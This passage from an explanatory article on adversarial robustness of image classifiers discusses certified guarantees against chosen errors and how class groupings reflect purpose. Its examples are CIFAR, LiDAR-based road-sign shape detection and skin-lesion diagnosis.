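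can make the classifier give $t$, where $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and votes of 70% for cat, 29% for dog and 1% for truck, the guarantee is 0.27 against dog and 0.71 against truck. A plain score would record only the 0.27. In practice, Xin and colleagues estimate the votes from samples, so the guarantee holds with a stated confidence. When they trained a CIFAR-10 network to prevent one chosen error, the share of pictures with a guarantee of at least 0.5 against it rose to 92%, compared with 58% for the best method that treats all errors alike. Overall accuracy stayed about the same.

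### Who chooses the groups

Any graded score depends on who chose the groups and why. The official superclasses of CIFAR-100 put babies and men together under "people", so mistaking one for the other counts as mild, while mistaking a pickup truck for a tractor counts as serious. For a car's braking system, confusing the two vehicles hardly matters. *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* describes groupings for different purposes. One divides 365 kinds of scene into private and non-private, which would suit a tool that protects people's holiday photographs.

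Classes can also be grouped by a physical property that is hard to fake. Chandrasekaran, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness*, grouped road signs by shape and detected the shape with LiDAR, which measures distances with a laser. Stickers on a stop sign could make an image classifier label it a speed limit sign, but the LiDAR still detected an octagon. An attacker who can change only the picture can then cause confusion only between signs of the same shape, so this protects drivers only if the dangerous confusions are between signs of different shapes.

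The danger of an error often doesn't match how similar the confused classes are. A malignant mole and a benign one look alike and would be next to each other in most class trees, so a score based on similarity would rate confusing them among the mildest errors. Training a classifier to avoid such errors may also be harder. When Bertinetto and colleagues shuffled the classes in their tree so that it no longer matched appearance, their methods became much worse at keeping mistakes within nearby branches.

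Xin and colleagues tested this on pictures of skin lesions, treating the error of calling a malignant lesion benign as ten times as serious as the reverse. The share of serious cases with a guarantee rose from 21% for the best ordinary method to 34%. Without any attack, the share of malignant lesions that the classifier recognised rose from 25% to 41%, so it still missed more than half of them.
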